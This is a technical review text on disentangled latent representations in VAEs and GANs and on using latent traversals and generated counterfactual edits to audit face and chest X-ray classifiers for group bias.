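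The scores measure different properties, so they can disagree. The mutual information gap (MIG) measures how much more the most informative coordinate reveals about each factor than the next most informative one does. Modularity measures whether each coordinate depends on at most one factor. If two coordinates are identical copies of age, modularity can be perfect although the gap for age is zero. If a single coordinate records both age and glasses and the others record neither, both factors can have a large gap, but the coordinate isn't modular. In the experiments, modularity was the only one of the six scores that didn't generally agree with the others. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), which extends the study to more than 14,000 models, also reports that the scores don't always agree on which models are disentangled.

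All six scores measure properties of the codes that the encoder assigns to images. They don't measure how the generated image changes when someone changes a code, so a high score supports the claim about prediction more directly than it supports the other two.

Even the independence of the coordinates depends on which codes an analyst uses. A stronger penalty generally made the coordinates of randomly sampled codes less correlated, but for most of the methods it made the coordinates of the encoder's means more correlated. Analysts usually work with the means, so the coordinates they use can be correlated even when the VAE was trained to make them independent.

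### What newer identifiability results add

A model is identifiable if the distribution of its outputs determines its latent coordinates, apart from harmless changes such as reordering them. Researchers have recently looked for plausible assumptions that guarantee this.

*Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (Allen, 2024, revised April 2026) considers generators whose latent coordinates are independent. It defines such a generator as disentangled if each coordinate controls its own independent factor of the output distribution. Allen proves that this happens exactly when the generator meets two conditions. Small steps along different coordinates must change the image in perpendicular directions, and the size of the change from a step in one coordinate must not depend on the values of the other coordinates. Under these conditions, the factors are unique up to order and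 sign.

For example, the latent coordinates of a dot in the plane could be its distance from the centre and its angle. Changes in distance and changes in angle move the dot in perpendicular directions, so the first condition holds. The second fails because the same change in angle moves the dot farther when it is farther from the centre. Both conditions hold if the coordinates are the dot's horizontal and vertical positions.

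Allen also explains why VAEs only tend towards disentanglement. The diagonal posterior encourages the conditions for it only on average over noisy codes, and it enforces the second condition only approximately. His analysis excludes points where two coordinates change the image equally strongly. Rolínek and colleagues' mechanism also favours no particular direction at those points.

The factors in real data are often correlated. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) allows this by replacing independence with the assumption that every combination of factor values can occur. Altitude and temperature are correlated but satisfy this assumption, because there are heated rooms on mountains. The paper also requires the coordinates to have perpendicular effects, and any interaction between them to already show when they vary one at a time.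 Under these conditions, the model is identifiable up to reordering and possibly nonlinear rescaling of its coordinates.

The assumption that factor values can occur in every combination largely determines which factors are recovered. Simon and colleagues use the example of a ball on a rectangular field. Every horizontal position can occur with every vertical one, but the largest distances from the centre occur only at the angles of the corners, so the assumption selects horizontal and vertical position. On a curved section of a running track, the same assumption would select distance and angle. The recovered factors therefore depend on which combinations the data contain, and may differ from the concepts that people would choose.

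For faces, the assumptions are hard to check. Smiling and ageing both deepen lines around the mouth, so their effects on the pixels may not be perpendicular. A collection of faces may also lack some combinations of factors, such as children with beards. The theorem for independent factors allows at most one of them to be normally distributed, which excludes the standard normal codes of most VAEs and GANs. The theorem for correlated factors assumes a bounded range.

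Simon and colleagues trained 720 invertible networks on artificial data that met their assumptions. The networks trained without a penalty for non-perpendicular effects fitted the data well but failed to recover the factors. Those trained with the penalty often recovered the factors nearly perfectly, even when the factors were correlated. The data had at most nine factors, and enforcing perpendicular effects efficiently in large models remains an open problem.

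They also repeated the test of replacing the diagonal posterior with a more flexible distribution. One disentanglement score fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites and from 0.53 to 0.18 on 3DShapes, a collection of simple rendered scenes. This agrees with Rolínek and colleagues' earlier result. The paper presents its theory as a challenge to the claim that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible, but the theory doesn't contradict Locatello and colleagues' theorem, which applies only without such assumptions.

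Labels are a more direct way to fix an axis. If training rewards a model for predicting age from $z_1$, a rotation that spreads age over several coordinates increases the loss. But labels fix only the coordinates they apply to, and the others can still rotate among themselves. Changing $z_1$ can also change whether the face has glasses, unless training discourages it.

### Unused coordinates

Some coordinates of a VAE have no meaning because the decoder ignores them. An unused coordinate incurs no penalty in training, because the encoder can give it a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every image. Suppose that a coordinate instead carries information with a noise level of $\sigma_j = 0.1$, and that its means vary enough across images to give the codes a total variance of 1. Its average penalty is

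$$\tfrac12\left(0.99 + 0.01 - 1 - \log 0.01\right) \approx 2.3.$$

Using the coordinate this way lowers the total loss only if it reduces the reconstruction loss by more than 2.3. With $\beta = 4$, the threshold is 9.2. Details that matter little for reconstruction may therefore get no coordinate, even if a classifier depends on them.

Rolínek and colleagues call a latent coordinate active if the encoder's means for it have a standard deviation above 0.5, and passive otherwise. Checking this first saves effort, because a traversal of a passive coordinate gives the same image at every step, so an attack along it can't succeed.

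A passive coordinate, which the decoder never uses, may still seem informative in a prediction test. The encoder's means for it are close to 0, but tiny differences between them may correlate with age, for example. If an analyst rescales every coordinate to the same variance before fitting a predictor, those differences become as large as the ones in other coordinates, and the predictor can use them to estimate age.

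### Traversing one coordinate

The simplest way to interpret a coordinate is to change its value and look at the resulting images. This shows the coordinate's effect only for the starting codes that were tried. The effect may differ for other codes, and another training run may not produce the same axis. If one coordinate controls two correlated attributes, they change together, and more images from the same traversal won't separate them.

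Looking at every coordinate by hand takes too long when there are many. Bairouk, Maras and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Latent Pathways*, automated the process for a VAE with 32 latent coordinates that supplies a steering network for a car. For a given road image and coordinate, the tool decodes two codes,

$$z + 2\sigma_j e_j \quad \text{and} \quad z - 2\sigma_j e_j,$$

where $e_j$ has a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere, and $\sigma_j$ is the encoder's standard deviation for that image. It subtracts the second image from the first, keeps the pixels with the top 10% of differences, and uses a segmentation network to find which kinds of object those pixels belong to. The result might be that coordinate 5 represents "road".

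That label identifies where the image changed, but not how, such as whether the road became brighter or began to curve. The tool also keeps a tenth of the pixels even when every difference is tiny, so a coordinate with almost no effect can still get a label. Because the subtraction keeps signs, the tool selects pixels that become brighter as $z_j$ rises and misses those that become darker.

The step size is also a problem. The tool moves each coordinate by $2\sigma_j$ in each direction, and $\sigma_j$ is small for active coordinates but about 1 for passive ones. If an active coordinate has $\sigma_j = 0.1$, the tool moves it by only 0.2, although its values typically vary by about 1 across images. It moves a passive coordinate by about 2. Basing the step on how much each coordinate varies across images would make the comparison fairer.

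Bairouk and colleagues also measure how much each coordinate affects steering. If $\hat y^+$, $\hat y^-$ and $\hat y^0$ are the steering commands for the raised, lowered and original codes, the impact score is

$$I_j = \frac{|\hat y^- - \hat y^0| + |\hat y^+ - \hat y^0| + |\hat y^+ - \hat y^-|}{3}.$$

In the 10% of cases with the largest steering errors, the scores ranged from about 0.1 to 2.5, and coordinate 2 varied most. In the 10% with the smallest errors, the scores stayed below 0.5. The score can show which coordinates the steering network responds to without anyone naming them, but it has the same problem with step sizes.

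### Directions from labelled codes

An attribute can correspond to a direction that combines several coordinates. *Rayleigh EigenDirections (REDs)* (Balakrishnan, Gadde and colleagues, 2022) describes a common method that trains a linear classifier to recognise an attribute from the code, then moves the code along the classifier's normal, the direction perpendicular to its decision boundary. Rotating the codes also rotates the normal, so moving along it produces the same images. The rotation argument is therefore a problem for naming individual coordinates, but not for this method.

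The normal is the direction in which the classifier's score rises fastest for a given change in the code. Moving the code in this direction may also change other attributes. Suppose a generator's codes $z$ follow a standard Gaussian distribution, and $a$ and $g$ are unit vectors. If $a \cdot z$ measures age and $g \cdot z$ measures how likely glasses are, the correlation between the two measures across generated images is $a \cdot g$. A unit step along the age direction also changes the glasses measure by $a \cdot g$.

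When the age and glasses directions have a correlation of 0.5, moving a latent code one unit along the age direction also moves it half a unit along the glasses direction. This isn't a fault of the classifier, because if older people wear glasses more often in the training photographs, an accurate generator has to reproduce that. In this linear setting, it can do so only if the two directions aren't perpendicular.

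The usual remedy is to remove the part of the age direction that lies along the glasses direction, which leaves $a - 0.5g$. A unit step along this new direction leaves the glasses measure unchanged and still produces 87% of the ageing. If the correlation is 0.95, only 31% remains, so the same ageing requires a much longer step, which may lead to codes unlike those seen in training. The remedy works only for attributes with labels, so any other attribute correlated with age can still change.

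Balakrishnan and colleagues compared such fixed directions with their own local method, which searches at each code for the direction that changes one set of features most while keeping another almost constant. The two gave similar results for most faces, but the local method failed more often for gender. Most generated faces look clearly male or clearly female, and a small step hardly changes this, so the local method has little change to measure. A linear classifier is trained on codes from both groups and can find a direction from one to the other. The local method also has difficulty with correlated features. When it was used to change a living room while keeping one piece of furniture fixed, the furniture often stayed in place but sometimes moved or changed style.

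### Directions from a GAN's features or weights

Other methods find directions without labels, and people name the directions afterwards. *GAN "Steerability" Without Optimization* (Spingarn Eliezer, Banner and Michaeli, 2020) describes one such method, GANSpace, which generates images from many random codes, applies PCA to the activations inside the generator, and finds the latent directions that best match the resulting components. PCA chooses the components that capture the most variation in the activations, so a component need not correspond to a single attribute, and attributes that vary together in the activations tend to share one.

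Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues compute latent directions directly from the generator's weights. The layer that receives the latent code computes $Wz + b$, and the singular value decomposition of $W$ gives perpendicular latent directions, ordered by how much they change the layer's output. This took 327 milliseconds for a large version of BigGAN, a GAN that generates images of ImageNet classes, compared with 14 hours for GANSpace. The ordering is guaranteed only for that layer's output. Later layers may amplify a small change or suppress a large one, so the first direction may not change the image the most.

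These directions often matched recognisable changes, such as changes in the camera's viewpoint or background blur, but the training images limit how separate the changes can be. In many datasets, small objects appear anywhere in the picture while large ones are always in the centre, so a direction that enlarges an object at the edge may also move it to the middle. A classifier that changes its label along that direction could be responding to the object's size, its position, or both.

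## When one group predominates along a latent dimension

The inputs at one end of a latent dimension often come mostly from one group. The group may be a class, such as the digit 7, a demographic group, such as women, or a patient group, such as those with heart failure or those X-rayed at the same hospital. A group predominates in part of a dimension if it makes up most of the inputs whose codes lie there.

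How to interpret a changed label depends on the kind of group. If an attack moves a latent code into a region containing mostly another class, the correct label may change along with the classifier's. The correct label should usually stay the same when the code moves into a region containing mostly another demographic group, so a change in the classifier's label suggests that the classifier treats people differently based on how they look. With patient groups, a change of label may be justified, because a patient's age or existing illness can be evidence for a diagnosis.

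### Measuring predominance

Suppose that $z_j$ is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in two groups, with a mean of 0 for the 800 inputs in group A and 1 for the 200 inputs in group B. Above $z_j = 1$ we would expect about 127 inputs from A (16% of 800) and 100 from B (half of 200). Group A therefore predominates there, even though B's values are higher on average. B makes up 44% of the inputs in this region, compared with 20% of the whole set. If the groups were the same size, B would make up 76% of the region.

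| Measure for the region above $z_j = 1$ | 800 A, 200 B | 500 A, 500 B |
|---|---|---|
| B's raw share | 44% | 76% |
| B's share divided by its base rate | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| B's odds divided by its overall odds | 3.15 | 3.15 |
| AUC (for the whole dimension) | 0.76 | 0.76 |

A group's base rate is its share of the whole dataset, and the odds are the number of inputs from B for each one from A. Comparing odds removes the effect of group size. Dividing B's share by its base rate doesn't fully remove it, because the share of a group that makes up half of the data can at most double.

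The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen member of B has a higher value than a randomly chosen member of A. The second value subtracted from the first has mean 1 and variance 2, so the AUC is $\Phi(1/\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.76$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. An AUC of 0.5 means that neither group tends to have higher values.

The raw share is the right measure of how errors are divided between the groups. If a classifier mislabels everything above 1, 56% of the mislabelled inputs belong to A. But the raw share does not show that the classifier mislabels half of B and only 16% of A.

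Base rates vary a lot between datasets. According to *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Black patients make up 4.8% of the chest X-ray dataset CheXpert and 46.8% of one from Emory University. If the odds that a patient is Black were 3.15 times as high in some region of a latent dimension as in the whole dataset, Black patients would make up 14% of that region in CheXpert and 73% in the Emory data, even though the dimension would separate the groups equally well in both.

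The same correction works for a single input. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) divides each group's predicted probability by that group's base rate, then rescales the results to add up to one. For an input at exactly $z_j = 1$ in the example, the raw probability of B is 29% and the corrected probability is 62%.

Generators also produce some groups more often than others. In *Balanced Face Dataset*, Mekonnen (2023) generated 10,000 random faces with StyleGAN, and a race classifier labelled 68.4% of them White, 9.8% Indian and 4.5% Black. Adding a latent direction for Black faces raised their share to 63.3%, and adding one for Indian faces raised theirs to 25.9%. Indian faces still didn't predominate, although their odds had more than tripled. These shares are uncertain because the classifier was about 80% accurate. If it mislabelled 5% of the White faces as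 Black, that would account for 3.4 percentage points of the original 4.5% Black share. The directions also came from this classifier's labels, so the test partly measures the classifier's consistency.

AUC may not reflect a difference in spread. If both groups centre on 0 but B has a standard deviation of 2, the AUC is 0.5. With equal group sizes, B would still make up 87% of the inputs above 2 and 87% of those below −2.

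Looking at one dimension at a time can also hide a large difference between groups. When a difference of 1 is spread evenly over 100 independent coordinates, as in the earlier rotation example, each coordinate alone has an AUC of only 0.53, but the best combination reaches 0.76. Similarly, *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) found no clear pattern by patient group in plots of the leading principal components of the models' image codes. Nearest-neighbour classifiers were close to chance at predicting race for almost all the models, but a small neural network could predict it from the same codes.

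The amount of group information in the images also depends on the dataset. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) trained classifiers to recognise patient groups in eleven pairs of medical dataset and attribute, and their AUCs ranged from 0.642 to 0.986.

### Where a difference between groups comes from

A latent dimension may separate two groups because it controls the visible features by which people recognise them. It may instead control something that is merely more common in one group, such as long hair. The way the data were collected can also produce a difference, for example if most photographs of one group came from the same studio. The encoder may also give one group unusual codes because its training data included few examples of that group.

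| Explanation | Test | Result that supports the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The group attribute | Traversal, with people labelling the images | People see the group change and nothing else |
| A correlate of the group | Comparing members of both groups who match on the correlate | The difference disappears |
| Sampling of the data | Equal group sizes, or data from other sources | The predominance disappears |
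| Artefact of the encoder | Retraining the encoder | The difference does not recur |

In the 800/200 example, making the groups equal in size removes A's majority above 1 but doesn't change the distance between the averages. It also doesn't correct for how the members of each group got into the dataset. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) studied a CheXpert sample in which Black patients were on average 5 to 8 years younger than White and Asian patients. Pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, appeared in 33% of scans from Black patients and in 41% to 42% of scans from the other two groups. The researchers resampled the test set to balance race, age and disease, which removed part of the difference between groups in true and false positive rates.

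Matching compares members of the two groups who share a trait, such as hair length. Suppose that 80% of group B and 20% of group A have long hair, and that $z_j$ averages 1 for long-haired people and 0 for short-haired people in both groups. The average is then 0.8 for group B and 0.2 for group A. The difference disappears if we compare only people with long hair, or only people with short hair, so the dimension tracks hair length and not group membership. We can match only on traits that someone has recorded. Matching can also control for too much. If we match men and women on facial hair, we remove one of the features by which people tell them apart.

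People can label traversals of faces, but not of every kind of image. Askari and Golnari note that clinicians can't tell a patient's race from a chest X-ray, so they can't judge whether a traversal has changed it. Experimenters have to use a classifier instead, and it may respond to the same correlates they are trying to rule out.

An encoder's individual axes can rotate when it is retrained, so it is fairer to compare how well the whole code separates the groups. Retraining on different data can also show whether the data caused the difference, although the evidence from medical classifiers is mixed. *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (2023) took networks trained to detect disease, froze all but the last layer, and retrained that layer to predict the patient's group. Networks originally trained on biased data retained more group information when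 the images contained more of it, but there was no significant association for networks trained on unbiased data.

Training data had less effect in a mammography study, *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction*. Three networks trained to estimate breast density could be adapted to predict race with AUCs of 0.79 to 0.83, compared with 0.95 for a network trained to predict race from the start. The result was about the same whether or not the density networks' training data included variation in race. Features useful for one purpose can evidently carry information about a group without any training examples that link the two.

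### Why predominance doesn't show what a classifier uses

Two groups can differ along a latent dimension $z_j$ when moving along it doesn't change a classifier's score. This can happen even in the linear case, however far apart the groups are.

The same is true of a classifier's internal features. Glocker and colleagues describe a case in which two tasks combine the same features differently. Suppose a network stores two independent features with equal variance, disease depends on their sum, and group membership depends on their difference. Each feature carries information about the group, and a new last layer could predict the group perfectly. But the sum and the difference are uncorrelated, so the disease prediction has no linear relationship with the group.

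A preprint of their study, *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021), gives an example. When the researchers applied PCA to a disease classifier's features, sex was clearly visible along the first component, disease along the second, and race mainly along the third and fourth. A plot of the classifier's outputs showed no obvious pattern by race or sex, but a plot can miss small effects, so this doesn't prove that the classifier ignored either attribute.

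In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between storing information about patients and using it. They encoded chest X-rays of 60,518 patients with six pretrained image models. For each of 24 patient attributes, they subtracted the part of the code that a linear model could predict from the attribute. They then retrained a linear classifier for each of ten findings and measured how far its AUC fell.

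| Attribute | AUC for predicting the attribute | Average fall in AUC for findings after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was harder to predict than sex or race but affected the classifiers much more. How strongly the attribute was associated with the finding among the patients best predicted the size of the fall, explaining 50.6% of the variance. The method removes only linear information. A small neural network could still predict sex from the altered codes with an AUC of 0.97 and race with an AUC of 0.91, so a nonlinear classifier might use both attributes.

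Removing group information can change how often a classifier makes errors on each group. Askari and Golnari erased the linear traces of sex, race and age from CheXpert codes and retrained small neural networks on the result. They measured underdiagnosis, where the classifier reports no finding for a patient who has one. Patients under 40 had been underdiagnosed more often than the largest age group, and erasure reduced the gap from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points with codes from the model BiomedCLIP and from 13.6 to 10.1 with codes from RAD-DINO. The classifiers' overall AUC dropped by about 0.02 and 0.01, respectively. With BiomedCLIP, the gap between Black and White patients also narrowed, from 9.5 to 4.4 points, but that change was within the margin of error.

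Kim and colleagues, by contrast, removed heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age together and found that the gaps between age groups did not narrow. The two studies measured different gaps, which may explain the disagreement. Kim and colleagues compared the AUC within each group, while Askari and Golnari counted errors at a fixed threshold. *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) points out that adding the same amount to every score in one group leaves the AUC within that group unchanged. This shift can still greatly change the number of errors at a fixed threshold. If the scores of sick patients are normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of 0 misses 16% of them. Lowering every score by 1 raises this to 50%.

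*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that classifiers for X-rays, eye disease and skin images encode information about age, race and sex, and concludes that this encoding leads to fairness gaps. The results on underdiagnosis support this conclusion for age, but Kim and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume it for every attribute that a network encodes.

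### What a label flip adds

If moving a code along $z_j$ flips the label, the classifier responds to something that changed in the image, which predominance alone can't show. In the linear case, $z_j$'s contribution to the average score gap between the groups is the product of the score change per unit of $z_j$ and the difference between the groups' averages on $z_j$. Suppose each unit raises a smile classifier's score by 0.5. In the 800/200 example, B's average is 1 unit higher, so faces from B score 0.5 higher on average than faces from A with the same expression, unless other coordinates offset the difference. If either the score change per unit or the difference in averages were zero, $z_j$ would contribute nothing to the gap.

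Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, applied this idea to a smile classifier that was 89.3% accurate on CelebA faces. They trained a GAN with 128 latent coordinates and trained an encoder to find the latent codes of real photographs. For each attribute, such as heavy makeup, they got a direction by fitting a linear classifier to separate 800 codes of faces with the attribute from 800 codes of faces without it. They balanced the two sets for smiling and for sex as CelebA records it, so that the direction would not reflect either. They then moved random codes up to one unit either way along the direction.

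Their main measure is the average change in the classifier's score $f$ when the code moves by the attribute direction $d$:

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[f(G(z+d)) - f(G(z))\big].$$

A second measure uses the labels, 0 or 1, instead of the scores. In both measures, changes in opposite directions cancel out. If 10% of faces flipped to "smiling" and another 10% flipped away from it, the second measure would be zero even though 20% of the labels had changed. Denton and colleagues therefore also counted the flips in each direction separately and graphed the rates.

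The classifier was sensitive to several directions that should be irrelevant to smiling, including those for youth and heavy makeup. Its scores changed roughly in proportion to the size of the step. The effect was larger for faces that started with a score between 0.3 and 0.7, as we would expect near a decision boundary. A step of one unit is only about 9% of the length of a typical 128-number code, so the classifications of faces far from the boundary were unlikely to flip.

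The classifier's errors on real photographs are consistent with it treating makeup as evidence of a smile. Among people who weren't smiling, it reported a smile for 19.0% of those with heavy makeup and 12.3% of the others. Among people who were smiling, it missed the smile for 4.1% of those with heavy makeup and 9.8% of the others. But people with and without heavy makeup differ in many other ways, so the error rates can't establish the cause.

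The traversals narrow down the cause of a flip but don't isolate it. The makeup direction often changed hair style or colour too, and sometimes added or removed a beard, so a flip shows only that the classifier responded to something in this mixture. The flip is a mistake only if the expression stayed the same. Denton and colleagues checked this themselves by looking at the images, and did not run a large study with human raters. They chose not to build a direction from CelebA's "male" label because it would change features that people associate with gender, not gender itself.

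### Face transects with human annotation

Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, had people annotate every generated face so they could measure unwanted changes instead of assuming there were none. They started from an earlier study of three commercial gender classifiers, which found the highest error rates for dark-skinned women in photographs of politicians from six national parliaments. Such a study is observational because it does not control how the faces vary. Balakrishnan and colleagues trained two gender classifiers, one on CelebA and one on the more balanced FairFace dataset. Both showed the same pattern on a copy of the parliament photographs.

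For the experimental test, the researchers used StyleGAN2 to generate "transects", sets of matching faces that differ in chosen attributes. Annotators first rated 5,000 random faces, and the researchers fitted linear models to those ratings to find a latent direction for each attribute. They then made each direction perpendicular to the others. Before this step, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine.

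Each of the 1,000 transects had eight faces, one for every combination of light or dark skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. Five people rated every face on each of eight scales, including age, makeup, facial hair and how fake the image looked. These faces and the first 5,000 required 520,000 ratings in total, which cost about $6,200 at 1.2 cents each. The researchers dropped images that looked fake or fell between categories, and then those of children and teenagers, which left 5,335 images.

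The classifiers again made more errors on women than on men. But when gender and hair length stayed the same, changing skin colour had no consistent effect. The classifiers mislabelled women with short hair more often than women with long hair, and a regression on all the ratings also showed effects of age, facial hair and makeup. In the parliament photographs, almost no light-skinned women had short hair, so an effect of hair length could look like an effect of skin colour.

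The observational error rates are still correct, since the classifiers did mislabel dark-skinned women more often in those photographs. The transects are evidence about why this happened. The observational result suggests fixing this by adding more dark-skinned women to the training data, whereas the transects suggest adding long-haired men and short-haired women of all skin colours.

The finding about skin colour is less secure than the large number of ratings suggests. When the generator turned a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman, it tended to add earrings, which nobody had rated. If earrings make the classifiers more likely to label a face female, they would have lowered the error rate for dark-skinned women and could have hidden an effect of skin colour. The generator also often gave men beards when it lengthened their hair, which probably explains why longer hair didn't cause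 more errors for men. The researchers ran the transects only on their own two classifiers, not on the commercial ones.

### A direction between patient groups

In *Visualizing chest X-ray dataset biases using GANs*, Liang, Ni and Balakrishnan (2023) used a latent direction to look for visual differences between racial groups in X-rays. They trained StyleGAN2 on 164,548 frontal images from CheXpert, found latent codes for a subset of real images, and used a linear classifier to get a direction from one group to another. Moving a code along that direction produced a series of gradually changing X-rays.

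Between White and Black patients, the shoulder bones and the right lung changed shape and the lungs became more opaque. Between Asian and White patients, the whole chest became larger. As a check, the researchers built a direction for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), and the heart grew as expected. This shows the method can find a known physical change, but these results are visual and come from a few sample images.

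The method does not separate race from its correlates. In Glocker and colleagues' CheXpert sample, Black patients were younger, and 49% of their scans came from women, compared with 40% for White patients. A direction between the two groups may therefore include some effects of age and sex. Matching the patients on both before fitting the direction would test this. The researchers also kept only reconstructed images that a race classifier assigned to the patient's recorded group. This removes poor reconstructions, but it also favours the features the classifier relies on.

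### Attacks on an encoder and the codes of older women

An attack can push the codes of one group towards a region where another group predominates. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and Ntoutsi (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Variational Autoencoders across Intersectional Subgroups*, tested this on CelebA with three VAEs whose code penalties had strengths $\beta = 1$, 5 and 10. They attacked 60 images each of young men, old men, young women and old women. The attack changed an image's pixels, within a limit per pixel, to move its code as far as possible, so it targeted the encoder and was not a latent attack. The changes were visible because weaker ones affected some images too little to allow a comparison.

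The researchers measured how much each attack changed the reconstructed image. With $\beta = 1$, older women, the smallest subgroup, had the highest median change. With $\beta = 5$, the changes were smaller for every subgroup, but older women were still the least robust. Group size can't be the whole explanation, since women as a whole were less robust than men even though they outnumbered them.

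They also ran age and gender classifiers on the reconstructions. The age classifier's accuracy before and after the attack was:

| Subgroup | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 5$ | $\beta = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young men | 67% → 45% | 65% → 68% | 70% → 63% |
| Old men | 97% → 80% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 97% |
| Young women | 90% → 62% | 92% → 88% | 90% → 88% |
| Old women | 88% → 72% | 90% → 77% | 88% → 78% |

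With $\beta = 5$ and $\beta = 10$, age accuracy fell most for older women, meaning more of them came out looking young. With $\beta = 1$, it fell most for young women. The samples are small. The 77% accuracy for older women represents 46 of 60 images, with a 95% confidence interval of about 65% to 86%. Older women also weren't the most affected group for gender with $\beta = 5$, where accuracy fell by 12 points for them and by 17 for older men.

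The researchers plotted the attacked codes of a few older women and found them among the codes of young women. They attribute this to a pull from the majority. But young women are the largest subgroup in CelebA, so a code displaced in a random direction would also tend to land near some of them. Random displacements of the same length would show how often this happens by chance. Retraining the VAE on equal numbers from each subgroup would show whether the shortage of older women made their codes less stable.

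### Audits with diffusion models

Newer audits often edit real photographs instead of generating faces from random codes. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the diffusion model InstructPix2Pix to change the apparent sex of people in photographs from the face datasets CelebA and LFW. Five annotators judged whether each edit had changed the right features and no others. Only 230 of 720 edited CelebA images and 144 of 632 from LFW passed. Five other annotators checked the images that passed and found that sex had changed as intended in 97% and 99% of them, respectively.

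A classifier for blond hair gave the two images different labels in 10.3% of the CelebA pairs, and a smile classifier did so in 18.1% of the LFW pairs. The diffusion model tended to remove makeup when it made a face more masculine, which may explain some of these differences. The annotators' guidelines allowed makeup to change because rejecting every such image would have been costly.

Training a classifier to give both images in a pair the same label reduced the flips to 2.5% and 9.2%, but did not make the groups' error rates more equal. Among people with the same true label, the largest difference between men and women in how often they got a given prediction rose from 47.1 to 51.0 percentage points on CelebA and from 7.7 to 8.7 on LFW.

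Jung and colleagues' explanation is that the edits don't change hair length, which is correlated with sex. Suppose again that 80% of women and 20% of men have long hair. A classifier that uses only hair length gives a certain label to 70% of long-haired people and 50% of short-haired people. Editing only the facial features never changes its prediction, but the classifier still gives that label to 66% of women and 54% of men. They prove that if a classifier's predictions don't change under such edits, the gap between the groups can't exceed the correlate's largest effect on those predictions. In this example, the limit is 20 points and the actual gap is 12.

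A low flip rate along a "sex" direction therefore doesn't rule out unequal treatment of men and women. An auditor also has to test directions for traits correlated with sex, such as hair length, especially directions along which one group predominates.

Other audits try to restrict what the edit can change. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) changes only the face, so that clothing and background can't explain a difference in a model's answers. Across 480 pairs, the average pixel difference was 0.141 inside the face and 0.022 outside it. This is evidence that the edits were local, but it doesn't show which facial features changed. *GANDiff FR* (2025) combines a GAN with a diffusion model to vary lighting, pose and expression independently across 10,000 faces. It attributes about 42% of the remaining bias in face recognition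 to lighting. Comparing raw error rates between groups would not have revealed this.

*AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025) uses a latent diffusion model to edit X-rays and covers ten classifiers and five diseases. It warns that some noise settings make the edited images vary too much. A label might then flip because of an unrelated change, so auditors need to know how often labels flip without the intended edit.

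*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) includes a control for this and tests the audit on classifiers with a known bias. The researchers trained classifiers for pleural effusion on data in which the disease was linked to the view (the position from which the X-ray was taken), with the strength of the link ranging from 0.50 to 0.95 in ten steps. They then changed the view in each test image and compared the effect on the classifier with that of a random change made without a generator. According to the paper, this showed that classifiers relied on the view, which ordinary accuracy figures had not revealed.

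The researchers also trained some classifiers on edited images to reduce this reliance, and audited them with a different generator from the one used in training. If they had used the same one, a classifier could have passed the audit by fitting that generator's edits.

*Counterfactual Marginalisation* builds a known demographic bias into its classifiers in a similar way. It removes from the training data 80%, 90% or 95% of the men with pleural effusion and of the women without it. If half of each sex had the disease before the removal, about 5% of the remaining men and 95% of the remaining women would have it at the strongest setting. The audit makes 16 versions of each patient's X-ray, covering both sexes and eight ages from 20 to 90. Because the researchers know which classifiers learnt from the most biased data, they can check whether the audit ranks the classifiers correctly.
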